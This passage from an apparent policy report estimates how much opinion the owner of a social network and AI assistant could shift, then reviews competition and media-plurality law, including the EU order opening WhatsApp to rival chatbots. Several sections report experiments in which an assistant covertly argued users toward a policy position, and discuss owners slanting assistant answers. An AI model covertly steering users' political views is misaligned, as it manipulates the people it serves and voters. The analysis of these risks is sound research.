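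The four groups would need about 8,700 people in total for an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of 0.12 SD, which is as large as the whole effect of switching on X's algorithm. Detecting an extra effect of 0.05 SD would take about 50,000. Measuring opinions beforehand might halve those numbers, but detecting a small extra effect would still take far more people than Velez and colleagues managed to enroll, so it would probably require the cooperation of a company that owns both services.

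## Estimating how much opinion one owner could move

Until someone runs such an experiment, there are two rough ways to estimate an owner's total influence. One measures how much voters depend on the owner for news and assumes they believe all of it. The other multiplies the effects found in experiments by the number of people who would experience them. For a large owner, the first method can give more than 20 points, while the second usually gives less than one.

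### Attention share and the power index

The economist Andrea Prat (2018) took the first approach in *Media Power*. He assumed that voters divide their attention equally among the sources they follow, so a voter who follows four sources gives each a quarter. An owner's attention share is the fraction of a voter's sources that it owns, averaged over all voters.

Suppose candidate B would win a share s of the vote if all reporting were unbiased. An owner with attention share a backs the other candidate and wins over that fraction of B's voters, so B's share falls to (1 − a) × s. The largest lead the owner can erase is the one that leaves B with exactly half:

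(1 − a) × s = ½, so s = 1 ÷ (2 × (1 − a)).

B's lead without the bias would have been s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1. Substituting for s gives the index:

power = a ÷ (1 − a).

An owner with a 20% attention share has a power of 25 points, enough to tie a race its candidate would otherwise lose by 62.5% to 37.5%.

This is deliberately a worst case. The owner cares only about winning and ignores profit and reputation. Voters don't suspect bias or switch to another source, and rival outlets don't respond. In the simplest version, each voter also acts on a single news item, picked at random from the sources they follow.

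For example, take 100 voters and three owners.

| | Owner A | Owner B | Owner C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention from 30 voters who follow only A | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention from 40 voters who follow B and C | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Attention from 30 voters who follow all three | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Attention share | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Share of voters reached | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Power, in points | 67 | 43 | 43 |

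A reaches the fewest people but has the most power, because half of its audience hears from nobody else. If one firm bought both B and C, it would have a 60% attention share and, in this model, could get any candidate elected.

The same arithmetic applies to an integrated owner. Someone who relies on X, Grok and one newspaper gives two-thirds of their attention to a single firm. In Prat's index, a merged owner has more power than the separate owners had in total. Two owners with 10% of attention each have 11 points of power apiece, but would have 25 if they merged. Martin and Yurukoglu's model of cable news gave the opposite result because the channels' audiences overlapped. Overlap doesn't reduce power in the simplest version of Prat's index, because each voter acts on only one item.

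Market share by revenue wouldn't measure how much a voter depends on one source. A firm's revenue may come mostly from films, advertising or, in SpaceX's case, renting out data centers. Prat notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* that news channels are usually a small part of the television business, which is mostly entertainment. So a channel could have little revenue and still be many people's only source of news.

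Audience figures are also not enough to estimate an owner's influence, because they don't show how much audiences overlap. Kennedy and Prat (2019), in *Where do people get their news?*, imagine a country of 15 million voters in which a newspaper, a channel and a website each have 5 million users. Every voter might follow exactly one of the three, or 5 million people might follow all of them and the rest none. Only a survey that asks each person about all their sources can distinguish these cases.

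### The most powerful American media groups

Prat used a 2012 telephone survey that asked Americans which news sources they followed regularly. Kennedy and Prat repeated the exercise with a 2017 online survey that asked about the past week.

| Group | Power in 2012, in points | Power in 2017, in points |
|---|---|---|
| News Corp (Fox News, *Wall Street Journal*) | 22 | 12 |
| Comcast (NBC, MSNBC) | 15 | 5 |
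| Time Warner (CNN) | 12 | 5 |
| ABC | 7 | 5 |
| NPR | 6 | 2 |
| Yahoo News | 6 | 3 |
| *New York Times* | 3 | 3 |
| Facebook | less than 1 | 6 |

The 2012 figures come from Prat's 2015 draft of *Media Power*. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because people reported more sources in the online survey, which lowers each source's share of attention. In 2017, Facebook reached more people than News Corp (52% against 46%) but had only half as much power, because Facebook's users tended to follow more sources.

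Prat then dropped the assumption that everyone believes what they are told. If only a fraction v of voters are naive in this sense, the formula becomes

power = va ÷ (1 − va).

He chose v to match the top of DellaVigna and Kaplan's range for the effect of Fox News, 0.7 points of vote share. That required only 8.5% of voters to be naive, and it cut News Corp's power from 22 points to 1.6. Judging by the spread of presidential results over the previous 50 years, 1.6 points would close the gap in about one election in ten. An owner who always backs the same party would change the winner in only about half of those, because that party would have won the other half anyway.

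The 8.5% is uncertain. Martin and Yurukoglu's correction to the record of which towns had Fox would roughly halve it. But when Prat used their separate estimate of how viewing time affects votes, the power of Fox News alone came to 8.7 points instead of 1.4.

### Attention shares for platforms and assistants

Counting Facebook as a news source is debatable, because users and their friends choose much of what appears in a feed. But a company that can change its algorithm to favor certain news can influence readers without writing any, as Kennedy and Prat argue about news aggregators. The case for counting an AI assistant is stronger, because it also writes the answer.

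No one appears to have published an attention share for an AI assistant, and the closest work measures other things. *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated* (Nielsen, 2026) measures how heavily four AI tools rely on a few news brands, compared with older ways of finding news. This helps show which publishers gain, but not how much people depend on the tools' owners. *Change and continuity in who dominates the online attention economy* (Nielsen, 2026) finds that ten platforms account for about half of the time Americans spend online, but that time includes email and shopping.

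A rough estimate can start from Pew's October survey, in which 8% of American adults were using chatbots for election information. If each of them also followed six other sources, which is close to the 2017 average, all chatbots together would have an attention share of 8% ÷ 7, or 1.1%. Their combined power would be about 1.2 points even if every user believed everything the chatbots told them. That power will rise if more people turn to chatbots, and the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026) describes the share of people who get news this way as small but growing.

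### An estimate from measured effects

The second approach multiplies four quantities:

shift in support = share of voters reached × share of those exposed × effect on those exposed × share of the effect that lasts.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) argued for counting exposure separately from persuasion. They estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot would cost a campaign $48 to $74, compared with $100 by conventional methods. But they thought conventional methods were much easier to scale, because campaigns struggle to get people to talk with a chatbot. The owner of a popular assistant already has users, but still has to get them to talk about politics.

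Assume that an assistant reaches 40% of voters. That may be reasonable for Meta AI in some countries, but it is far too high for Grok, which has 117 million monthly users worldwide. Assume too that covert persuasion works as well as it did in the UBI experiment, where eight weeks of it moved support by 1 point. That 1 point is an average over everyone in the covert group, including the 40% who never encountered the subject, so multiplying by exposure again would count it twice. The shift is therefore

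0.40 × 1 = 0.4 points.

The experiment's 95% interval, −1.6 to 3.7 points, becomes −0.6 to 1.5. If people vote at the end of the eight weeks, the estimate does not have to be adjusted separately for fading, because the final survey already reflected any fading up to then.

For overt persuasion, assume that 2% of the people reached have one conversation, worth 21 points as in the same experiment:

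0.40 × 0.02 × 21 ≈ 0.17 points.

That figure applies if they vote immediately. In the contest with expert persuaders, roughly 14% of the effect remained after five to ten months. If the same share lasts here, the shift falls to about 0.02 points.

A shift in support changes the margin between two sides by twice as much, because each voter who switches subtracts a vote from one side and adds one to the other. If an even race moves by 0.4 points, the result is 50.4% to 49.6%, a margin of 0.8 points. Under the overt estimate, the margin changes by about 0.34 points, or 0.05 after the effect fades.

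These numbers are probably too high for a real campaign. In the UBI experiment, the assistant argued against whatever each person already believed, so supporters and opponents could both move in the intended direction. An owner who wants a policy to pass gains no votes by persuading people who already favor it, so in an evenly divided electorate the estimates would fall by about half. UBI is also an easier subject for persuasion than most, as Velez and colleagues point out.

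### Which input matters most

Doubling any input doubles the estimate, so the inputs that matter most are those that could plausibly be many times larger or smaller. The table starts from the overt estimate, a shift of 0.17 points, and changes one input at a time. The ranges are rough judgments.

| Input | Starting value | Low value and resulting shift | High value and resulting shift |
|---|---|---|---|
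| Voters reached | 40% | 10%: 0.04 points | 60%: 0.25 points |
| Users who have an overt conversation | 2% | 1%: 0.08 points | 16%: 1.34 points |
| Effect of the conversation | 21 points | 5 points: 0.04 points | 21 points: 0.17 points |
| Share of the effect that lasts | 100% | 14%: 0.02 points | 100%: 0.17 points |

Only the share of users who have an overt conversation can raise the estimate above one point. Its high value, 16%, comes from Pew's survey, in which about that share of chatbot users were looking for election information. Using this value assumes that the owner could turn every such user's request into open advocacy, which many of them would notice. If the share were about 5%, the estimate for overt persuasion would match the one for covert persuasion.

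This is also the input that owning a network would raise most, since a feed can prompt people to ask political questions.

If people vote a month after the conversation, and the effect fades as fast as it did in the 2025 UK experiments, 0.06 to 0.07 of the original 0.17 points would remain. The effect faded more slowly in an immigration experiment by Chen and colleagues, where 57% remained after five weeks. At that rate, about 0.10 points would remain.

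Timing may matter for covert persuasion too. Among people whose conversations offered an opening to mention UBI in the day before the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099 SD, nearly three times the average. Those people may have differed from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. The covert estimate is uncertain mainly because the effect itself could be zero.

### Why feed effects don't fit into the sum

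In one experiment, switching on X's algorithm increased the weight people gave to issues that Republicans stress by 4.7 points, but did not change their party identification. This effect can't be added to the figures above, because it is a change in priorities and nobody has measured the rate at which priorities convert into votes. A voter who comes to care more about inflation, for example, may still think the Democrats would handle it better.

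Most X users already use the algorithmic feed, so current opinion polls reflect whatever it has done to them. An owner could add only the effect of slanting the algorithm further, which the experiment didn't measure because it compared the algorithm with a chronological feed. Adding the feed's effect to the assistant's would also double-count anyone persuaded by both.

### Why the two methods disagree

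Suppose that the 40% of voters who follow the assistant each follow six other sources too. The assistant's attention share is then 5.7%, and Prat's worst-case formula gives it a power of 6 points, whereas covert persuasion would change the margin by 0.8 points.

Most of this gap comes from different assumptions about how readily voters believe what they are told. In the worst case, everyone whose one news item comes from the assistant votes as its owner wants. In the UBI experiment, eight weeks of covert arguments changed the position of about one person in a hundred. If only 8.5% of voters are naive, Prat's formula gives 0.5 points, close to the covert estimate. This supports the explanation, although the agreement is partly luck, since the 8.5% comes from a television channel's effect in 2000.

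The estimate from experiments could still understate how much opinion a determined owner could move. It covers one assistant arguing about one policy for eight weeks, whereas NTV's coverage of a whole national campaign had an effect of 8.9 points.

### Comparison with close elections

| Contest | Winning margin, in points |
|---|---|
| Florida, US presidential election, 2000 | 0.01 |
| Michigan, US presidential election, 2016 | 0.2 |
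| Poland, presidential runoff, 2025 | 1.8 |
| Brazil, presidential runoff, 2014 | about 3 |
| UK referendum on EU membership, 2016 | 3.8 |

The covert estimate of 0.8 points is larger than the margins in Florida and Michigan but much smaller than the other three. The top of its interval, about 3 points, also exceeds Poland's margin and roughly matches Brazil's. *Who Controls the Votes?* (Kurczy, 2018) compared the power of the Brazilian broadcaster Globo with that Brazilian margin. The overt estimate of 0.34 points exceeds only the two American margins, and after fading it exceeds only Florida's. If the estimates are double the true effect, as they would be for a one-sided campaign in an evenly split electorate, covert persuasion could still have reversed the result in Michigan, but overt persuasion could not.

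Donald Trump would have won the 2016 election even without Michigan, but not if he had also lost Wisconsin and Pennsylvania, which he won by between 0.7 and 0.8 points each. A uniform change of 0.8 points in the margin would have been just enough to flip all three states.

By Prat's method, which uses the national popular vote, the gap between the top two candidates would be smaller than 0.8 points in about 5% of presidential elections, and an owner loyal to one party would change the winner in about half of those. Recent presidential elections have been closer than the 50-year average, so the chance that such an owner would change the winner is probably somewhat higher today.

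## Competition law and access for rival assistants

The estimates so far assume that people keep using the owner's assistant. If a rival's assistant is just as easy to reach, people who distrust the owner's can switch to it, and others can compare the two. Competition law (antitrust law in the United States) is the main tool for stopping an owner from making rival assistants harder to reach.

### Ability and incentive to exclude

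Foreclosure means shutting rivals out of a market by denying or worsening their access to something they need. The owner of a network can foreclose rival assistants by keeping them away from its users, as Meta did in WhatsApp, or by withholding material that its own assistant uses. In June 2025 X changed its developer terms to forbid others from training AI models on its posts, while Grok continued to train on them.

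Competition authorities usually ask whether a firm could foreclose its rivals and whether it would gain by doing so. Its ability to foreclose them depends on how easily they can reach users another way, and its incentive depends on what it would give up. Suppose 10 million people use rival assistants inside a messaging app, and the app's owner collects €1 a year in access fees for each of them. Excluding the rivals would cost the owner €10 million a year in fees. If each user of the owner's own assistant is worth €5 a year, the owner breaks even when 20% of the rivals' users switch to it. If 30% switch, the owner gains €15 million and exclusion is profitable, but if only 10% switch, it gains €5 million, which doesn't cover the lost fees.

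An owner who also wants political influence would have a stronger incentive to exclude rivals. If influence over each user is worth another €5 a year to that owner, the break-even point falls to 10%. An authority that counted only profits could wrongly conclude that the owner had no reason to exclude anyone. Adelson's losses on *Israel Hayom* suggest that some owners will give up profit for influence.

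Even ordinary commercial incentives are hard to prove in court. In 2018 a federal judge let the telecom company AT&T buy Time Warner, which owned CNN. The government had argued that AT&T would charge rival distributors more for Time Warner's channels, but the judge found the evidence too weak.

Integration can also improve a product. Grok can read the post a user is asking about without the user copying it into another app, and Meta AI requires no new account. A joint owner may also charge less, because separate firms would each add a profit margin, though this matters little while the assistants are free. But an efficiency only justifies the conduct that produces it. The time people may save by having Meta AI in WhatsApp's search bar doesn't justify removing ChatGPT from WhatsApp, because the removal doesn't make Meta AI any better.

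### Meta's ban and the order to lift it

Companies talk to their customers on WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. AI firms had used this interface to offer general-purpose assistants that people could message like any other contact. *WhatsApp as a Stress Test for Interim Measures in EU’s Competition Law* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites OpenAI's report that 50 million people used ChatGPT this way.

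On October 15, 2025, Meta changed its terms to bar AI providers from WhatsApp's business interface when AI was the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality", as quoted by the Italian Competition Authority. Meta alone would decide which services that covered. An airline could keep a bot that rebooked flights, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT. A business could still hire an AI company to answer its customers, but it could not let that company train general models on the messages, according to the terms quoted by Gomes (2026), a commissioner at Brazil's competition authority. When the ban took full effect on January 15, 2026, Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left on WhatsApp.

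The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, opened an investigation on December 4, 2025. On February 9 it sent Meta a statement of objections, which formally sets out a preliminary case. *Commission notifies Meta of possible interim measures* (2026) says that Meta probably dominates consumer messaging in Europe and was probably abusing that position by refusing rivals access. The Commission also said it intended to impose interim measures, temporary orders that apply while an investigation continues.

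Interim orders exist because investigations are slow. They take almost four years on average, according to a study Kirkwood cites. The Commission's case over Google's shopping service began in 2010, reached a decision in 2017 and ended in the courts in 2024. But to impose an interim order, the Commission must show an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of "serious and irreparable" harm to competition. Officials and lawyers regard that standard as very demanding.

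On March 4 Meta offered to readmit rival assistants for a fee. Dataconomy reported a price of €0.049 to €0.1323 per message, depending on the country. At that price, a user who received ten replies a day would cost the assistant's maker roughly €15 to €40 a month, before the cost of running the model. No firm could bear that cost for long on a free assistant. On April 15 the Commission sent further objections, concluding that the fee had the same effect as the ban. It also extended its case to Italy, according to the European Commission's *WhatsApp soll zugänglich bleiben für KI-Assistenten anderer Anbieter* (2026). In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

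The European Commission issued its order on June 9. Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before October 15, 2025, including free access, and must keep them until the investigation ends. If Meta disobeys, it could face a fine of up to 10% of annual turnover and daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, added a time limit of June 2029 in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026).

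The Meta order is the Commission's second interim measures order under the current regulation. The first, against the chipmaker Broadcom, came less than seven years earlier, on October 16, 2019, as HSF Kramer's *A first in 20 years EU Commission imposes interim measures on Broadcom* (2019) confirms. Some news outlets, including the Irish Sun in *Meta told to give competing AI chatbots WhatsApp access*, wrongly called the Meta order the first in 17 years, probably because the Commission's own press release dated the Broadcom decision to 2009. Ribera gave the correct year that same day.

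ChatGPT returned to WhatsApp in the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) on July 13, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT returns to WhatsApp in Europe*. Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, its lawyers at Slaughter and May report. The Commission published the full decision on October 20. The main investigation is still open, and the Commission has yet to prove an infringement to the full standard.

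### How strong Meta's defense is

Meta argues that WhatsApp is not an important route to users for AI companies, because people can find assistants in app stores, on websites and on their devices. The argument is persuasive for ChatGPT, since most of its users evidently reach it without WhatsApp. It is less persuasive for small assistants such as Luzia and Poke, which are not well known enough to draw people to their own apps. Poke's developer was one of the companies that complained.

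Steptoe's *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants* explains that when a dominant firm refuses access for the first time, authorities generally have to show that rivals can't do without it. The threshold is lower when a firm withdraws access it had granted voluntarily. In February 2025, the EU's highest court also ruled that access need not be indispensable if the dominant firm built the platform for others to use as well as itself. That case concerned Google's refusal to admit an electric-car charging app to Android Auto. Meta built the WhatsApp interface for other businesses, so the precedent favors the Commission.

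Steptoe nevertheless expects indispensability to be central to the final decision. The courts have also blocked an urgent Commission order before. In 2001 the Commission imposed interim measures on the data company IMS Health, but a court suspended them within months, and the Commission eventually withdrew them.

Meta also told Republic World, in *WhatsApp Told to End Contractual Terms That Could Shut Rival AI Chatbots* (2025), that chatbots had strained systems not designed to support them. That strain could justify limits on traffic or a fee to cover its cost, but it is a poor justification for a ban based on the type of service sending the traffic. According to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, the published decision rejected Meta's argument about strain and the claims that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored real access.

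Meta's complaint about fairness has become stronger. A Meta spokesperson told Foo that the order let OpenAI use a paid product for free, "subsidised by the many European companies that pay" (*Meta ordered by EU to allow rival AI chatbots back on WhatsApp*). In June Meta was not charging ordinary businesses for replies to customers' messages. It resumed charging them on October 1, so a hotel in Lyon now pays for each reply to a guest and OpenAI doesn't. However, OpenAI competes with Meta AI and the hotel does not, so a fee on OpenAI would raise a rival's costs.

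### Italy, Brazil and everywhere else

The Italian authority had moved first, opening a case in July 2025 over Meta's decision to pre-install Meta AI in WhatsApp. In November it extended the case to cover the ban on rival assistants, and on December 24 it ordered Meta to suspend the ban in Italy. Meta complied by admitting rivals there for a fee, about €0.057 per message according to Digital Watch's *Italy becomes test case for WhatsApp AI chatbot monetisation*.

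Brazil's competition authority, CADE, issued its own order on January 12, 2026. A federal court soon suspended it (Norton Rose Fulbright, *Global convergence on the use of interim measures in competition law*). The court later reversed itself and found the order proportionate, and CADE's tribunal upheld it unanimously on March 4, according to CADE (2026). Meta then introduced a fee in Brazil as well. In April the tribunal upheld a penalty for breaking the order and decided that chatbots should operate without extra charges. A daily fine continues until Meta proves it has fully complied, according to the minutes of that session, *Ata de Sessão de Julgamento* (2026).

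Both authorities acted earlier than the Commission, partly because they faced less demanding legal tests. But Meta has changed its policy only where someone forced it to. Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) describes the situation as of mid-October.

| Where the WhatsApp user is | Rival general-purpose assistants | Meta's fee |
|---|---|---|
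| EEA, including Italy | Allowed | None since May 13 |
| Brazil | Allowed | Charged per message, despite CADE's ruling |
| Türkiye | Allowed since October 15 | None |
| Other countries | Barred unless the law requires access | Not applicable |

People in the United States, Britain and India therefore still have only Meta AI inside WhatsApp. Where rivals have returned, they are harder to reach than Meta AI. Someone who wants ChatGPT has to know that it is available and message its number, while Meta AI is already in the search bar. The Italian case about pre-installation could address that difference, but the Commission's June order does not.

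### Why merger control missed X and xAI

Competition authorities can block a merger before it happens, which is usually easier than breaking up a firm afterwards. They had little opportunity to do so with X and Grok. EU merger rules apply when control of a business changes hands on a lasting basis, and Musk controlled both X and xAI before and after the 2025 deal. American law likewise generally exempts a deal from advance notification if the same person already controls both sides, which usually means holding at least half of the votes or the right to name half of the board. The same reasoning applies to SpaceX's purchase of xAI in 2026. An American authority can still challenge an exempt deal, but here it would have to show that the deal reduced competition between companies Musk already ran.

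The relevant change of control was Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. American authorities had the chance to review that purchase and let the waiting period expire. Musk had no AI assistant at the time; he founded xAI the following year. Merger control applies to purchases, so an owner can avoid it by building the second business from scratch, as Meta largely did with Meta AI. Public-interest tests for media mergers have the same gap because they also apply only to mergers.

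Because authorities cannot challenge the mergers, they must rely on rules against abuse of dominance (or monopolization, in American law), which apply only to very powerful firms. WhatsApp probably qualifies in Europe. X would be much harder to classify as dominant because it has several larger competitors, so these rules are least likely to apply to the owner whose political aims are most obvious.

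### The American case against Meta

The US Federal Trade Commission sued Meta in 2020 over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. It argued that Meta had bought both to avoid competing with them, and asked the court to make Meta sell them. On November 18, 2025, after a trial, Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta.

The case depended on which services competed with Meta's. The FTC defined a market for apps that people use to keep up with friends and family, in which Meta's main rival was Snapchat. Boasberg found that the apps had changed too much for that definition to apply. Americans spent only 17% of their Facebook time and 7% of their Instagram time looking at posts from friends. Most of the rest went to videos from strangers, which TikTok and YouTube also provide. When people could not use Meta's apps, many went to those two services instead. The law required the FTC to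 prove that Meta had a current monopoly, whatever its position a decade earlier, and the FTC could not do so once the market included TikTok. The FTC appealed in January 2026.

This is consistent with the Commission's view of WhatsApp, which concerns private messaging in Europe, but it shows how competition law can miss political influence. TikTok may be a good substitute for Instagram for passing the time, which limits what Meta can charge advertisers but does little to limit what it can show the people who stay on Instagram. Selling WhatsApp and Instagram would have reduced the number of people one owner could reach, but each buyer could have added its own assistant.

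### The Digital Markets Act

The EU's Digital Markets Act sets duties in advance for the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, so the Commission does not have to prove harm to competition each time. Meta is a gatekeeper, but Steptoe concludes that none of the duties applied to the WhatsApp ban. The closest one requires WhatsApp to work with rival messaging services, and an AI assistant is not a messaging service. The Commission therefore used general competition law instead.

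The Digital Markets Act restricts the movement of data between a network and an assistant. A gatekeeper may not combine personal data from one of its main platforms with data from its other services unless the user consents. The Commission fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 for making users choose between paying for a subscription and letting it combine their data for advertising. The rule may be one reason Meta left the EU out when it began using AI conversations to choose posts and ads, though European privacy law is another.

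Virtual assistants are among the services that can make a firm a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act. The act defines them as software that handles requests and, based on those requests, gives access to other services or controls devices. An agent that books a table easily fits this definition, but a chatbot that only answers questions might not. The Commission's first list of gatekeeper services, in September 2023, included no assistants. If the Commission did designate one, its owner could not rank its own services above competitors' in the assistant's answers. This rule would cover services such as hotel booking and shopping, but not how the assistant treats political parties, since they are not services its owner sells.

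Access requirements can also delay a company's own assistant. In June 2026 Apple blamed the act for the delay of its new Siri in the EU, and said the Commission had rejected its plan to let rival assistants use the same iPhone functions. The Commission replied that Apple had simply asked to be exempt for at least 18 months, according to Agence Europe's *Meta has five days to restore free access to its WhatsApp platform*.

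X has none of the duties that the Digital Markets Act places on gatekeepers. It was large enough to be considered, but in October 2024 the European Commission decided that it was not an important gateway between businesses and their customers. That may be reasonable for the purposes of the act, since a network that matters a great deal to politicians and journalists can still matter little to shops.

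### Two precedents for remedies

If an authority or court finds that an owner has unlawfully foreclosed rivals, it can order a structural remedy, such as selling the assistant, or a behavioral one, such as giving rivals access. American courts and regulators have tried access remedies in the news business at least twice.

By the 1940s the Associated Press was itself powerful enough to exclude newspapers. Its members could not sell its news to outsiders, and a member could make it very hard for a local competitor to join. If the local member objected, an applicant needed a majority vote of all members and had to pay 10% of everything that members in the same city and time slot had paid AP since 1900. When the new *Chicago Sun* applied, its rival the *Chicago Tribune* objected. The members voted the *Sun* down, and the government sued AP.

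In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court ruled against AP by five votes to three. AP had argued that the *Chicago Sun* could buy news elsewhere and that the First Amendment protected AP from the suit. Justice Hugo Black answered that being refused by the largest news agency was a serious handicap even if others existed. He wrote that the amendment rests on the value of "diverse and antagonistic sources" and does not protect an agreement to keep others from publishing. The remedy was narrow. AP could still choose its members and decide what to report, but it could no longer let members count competition with an existing member against an applicant.

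A ban on discrimination worked in AP's case because it is easy to observe whether a newspaper receives AP's dispatches. Placement is harder to police, as regulators found when Comcast, the largest American cable company, took control of NBCUniversal in 2011. NBCUniversal owned the news channels MSNBC and CNBC, and Comcast could have hidden their competitors among the high channel numbers. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) therefore required Comcast to include independent news channels in any group of news channels it created.

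Bloomberg Television, which competes with CNBC, complained within five months that Comcast was ignoring the condition. Comcast replied that the rule did not apply to its existing lineups and that a few adjacent news channels did not make a group. FCC staff mostly sided with Bloomberg in May 2012. The full commission confirmed the decision in September 2013 and ruled that four news channels within five consecutive positions counted as a group. The condition expired in early 2018, so the dispute over its meaning took up nearly a third of the time it was in force.

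Bloomberg eventually got better positions, and Martin and Yurukoglu's research on Fox suggests that better positions bring viewers. But the condition worked late, and only for a company that could afford two years of litigation. A small AI firm might not survive a similar wait. A condition for AI assistants would also be harder to define, because an app has no channel numbers and its owner can redesign the screen every week. If an order required "equal prominence", someone would have to decide whether a button, a search suggestion and a contact in a list were equally prominent.

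A sale would avoid the need for this supervision. If SpaceX had to sell Grok, the new owner would have no reason to favor X, and Musk could no longer edit Grok's prompt. But users might lose the benefits of integration, and the buyer could be another company with political interests. No authority has proposed such a sale, and it would have no obvious legal basis without a finding of monopoly or an unlawful merger.

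### Antitrust and the marketplace of ideas

The legal scholar Maurice Stucke wants antitrust law to protect more than prices. His paper for the Institute for New Economic Thinking, *AI, Antitrust, and the Future of the Marketplace of Ideas*, starts from the old idea that truth tends to win when ideas compete freely. In the 1990s, American antitrust law dealt with economic harm and left the concentration of media ownership to the FCC. Stucke argues that this division no longer holds because a few technology companies now decide which information people see.

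Stucke's main example is Google. An assistant needs a search engine to answer questions about recent events, and Google owns both the leading search engine and the assistant Gemini. OpenAI asked to use Google's search results, and Google refused. In October 2025, Stucke asked several assistants about the killing of the political commentator Charlie Kirk the month before. Gemini's answer took the killing into account, while ChatGPT and Claude answered as if Kirk were still alive. Stucke adds that if Google ranked a publisher low, the publisher would become nearly invisible both to people who search and to any assistant that relies on Google's results.

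The bottleneck looks less severe in practice than in his example, because OpenAI's models found plenty of current sources without Google in the tests before the 2026 midterms. But the argument also applies to X, whose owner controls a large amount of breaking news and commentary and can decide which assistants may use it.

Stucke would require dominant firms to supply such inputs to rivals on fair and non-discriminatory terms. He also supports two bills that expired in Congress. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have stopped dominant platforms from favoring their own products, and the Ending Platform Monopolies Act would have barred them from owning a business that creates a conflict of interest. Of these proposals, the second bill comes closest to separating a network from its assistant. Stucke looks to the states to act because Congress is deadlocked.

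He does not think competition is sufficient. Networks funded by advertising profit from keeping people's attention, and outrage keeps it well, so another TikTok would have the same incentive. This concession is significant because it means a market with many owners could still serve people badly.

Critics of this approach say that competition authorities should not judge viewpoints. A regulator can measure a price increase, but it has no neutral way to measure whether conservatives or socialists have too small a share of the market for ideas, and the officials making that judgement work for a government with its own views. Justice Owen Roberts made this objection in his 1945 dissent, warning that the AP ruling could be a first step towards shackling the press. Critics also noticed that the *Sun* supported President Roosevelt, whose administration had brought the case, and that the *Tribune*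 detested him.

In June 2025 the FTC let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on the condition that Omnicom not join agreements to steer advertising away from publishers because of their politics. X, which had sued advertisers for leaving the platform, stood to benefit. The condition names no party, but enforcing it requires officials to decide when an advertiser's reason for avoiding a publisher is political.

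Stucke's proposals mostly withstand this objection, because an access rule can apply regardless of content. The Commission did not need to know whether ChatGPT leans left to order Meta to admit it, just as the Court did not need to assess what the *Sun* published. The objection is much stronger against using competition law to correct slant, because an authority that punished an assistant for one-sided answers would have to decide what a balanced answer was.

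### Choice and the owner's own slant

When rival assistants have access to a social network, people can get a second opinion in the same app. A WhatsApp user in Spain who doubts what Meta AI wrote about a housing bill can ask ChatGPT the same question in another chat. Even people who never do this may benefit a little, because the network's owner risks losing users if others notice a slant in its assistant's answers and talk about it.

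That protection is weakest against covert steering, because people who see nothing wrong with an answer have no reason to look for another. Those who do switch may choose an assistant that agrees with them, as most people did in the experiment by He and colleagues. The new assistant can also be slanted, as GPT was in the midterm tests.

An owner can also comply fully with an access order and still steer its users. If Meta AI began to favor one political party in every answer, Meta would still be obeying the Commission's June 9 order as long as ChatGPT remained available in another chat. The order also would not apply to the ranking of posts on Facebook and Instagram, and people can't replace that ranking without leaving the network.

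## Media-plurality law and limits on control over opinion

In April 2017 the European Commission approved a bid by 21st Century Fox, Rupert Murdoch's film and television company, for the whole of Sky, the British broadcaster. It attached no conditions because it expected no harm to competition. Fourteen months later the British government refused to allow the deal unless Fox gave up Sky's news channel. The Commission had examined whether the deal would raise prices or shut out rival broadcasters, while the British authorities had examined how much of the country's news one family would control.

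Media-plurality law limits control over opinion. A newspaper owner who buys the local radio station controls the news in both, even if competition from websites and billboards keeps advertising prices down. The Centre for Media Pluralism and Media Freedom, a research center in Florence, describes concentrated power over opinion as a danger in itself, whether or not the owner has abused its market position. A practical reason to act early is that an owner who already has great influence over voters can use it against politicians who try to limit it.

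### Opinion power and its three levels

Media-plurality rules limit what European lawyers call opinion power, the ability to influence how individuals and the public form opinions. The term comes from Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, which warned in a 1986 broadcasting case against letting anyone's opinion power become dominant. *The Political Power of Platforms* (Helberger, 2020) applied the idea to social networks, which European governments had mostly regulated as carriers of other people's speech.

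Helberger argued that the companies behind online platforms are also political actors. Google urged its users to oppose new copyright laws, and Uber and Airbnb mobilized their customers against rules that would have restricted the companies. A social network also has power over the newspapers, parties and governments that rely on it to reach people. Helberger warned that laws ordering platforms to police their users' speech could increase this power by confirming platforms as the governors of public debate.

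*Dealing with opinion power in the platform world* (Seipp, Helberger and colleagues, 2023) divides opinion power into three levels: the individual citizen, the newsroom and the wider media system. A firm that owns both a social network and an AI assistant can act at all three. X's ranking affects which posts about a strike a person sees, and Grok explains them. A newspaper that uses the same firm's model to summarize documents may take on the model's slant, even though the firm owns no part of the newspaper. If the newspaper gets many of its readers through X, a change in the ranking can also cut its income.

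In *Media Concentration Law*, Seipp (2023) checked existing European rules against these levels and found gaps at each. Only six EU countries included online media when measuring audience shares, and those six counted broadcasters' on-demand services but not news sites or social networks. Ownership limits did not cover companies that supply a newsroom's software or data. Merger rules focused on deals between similar companies and often had no clear limits on vertical ones.

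### American and German limits

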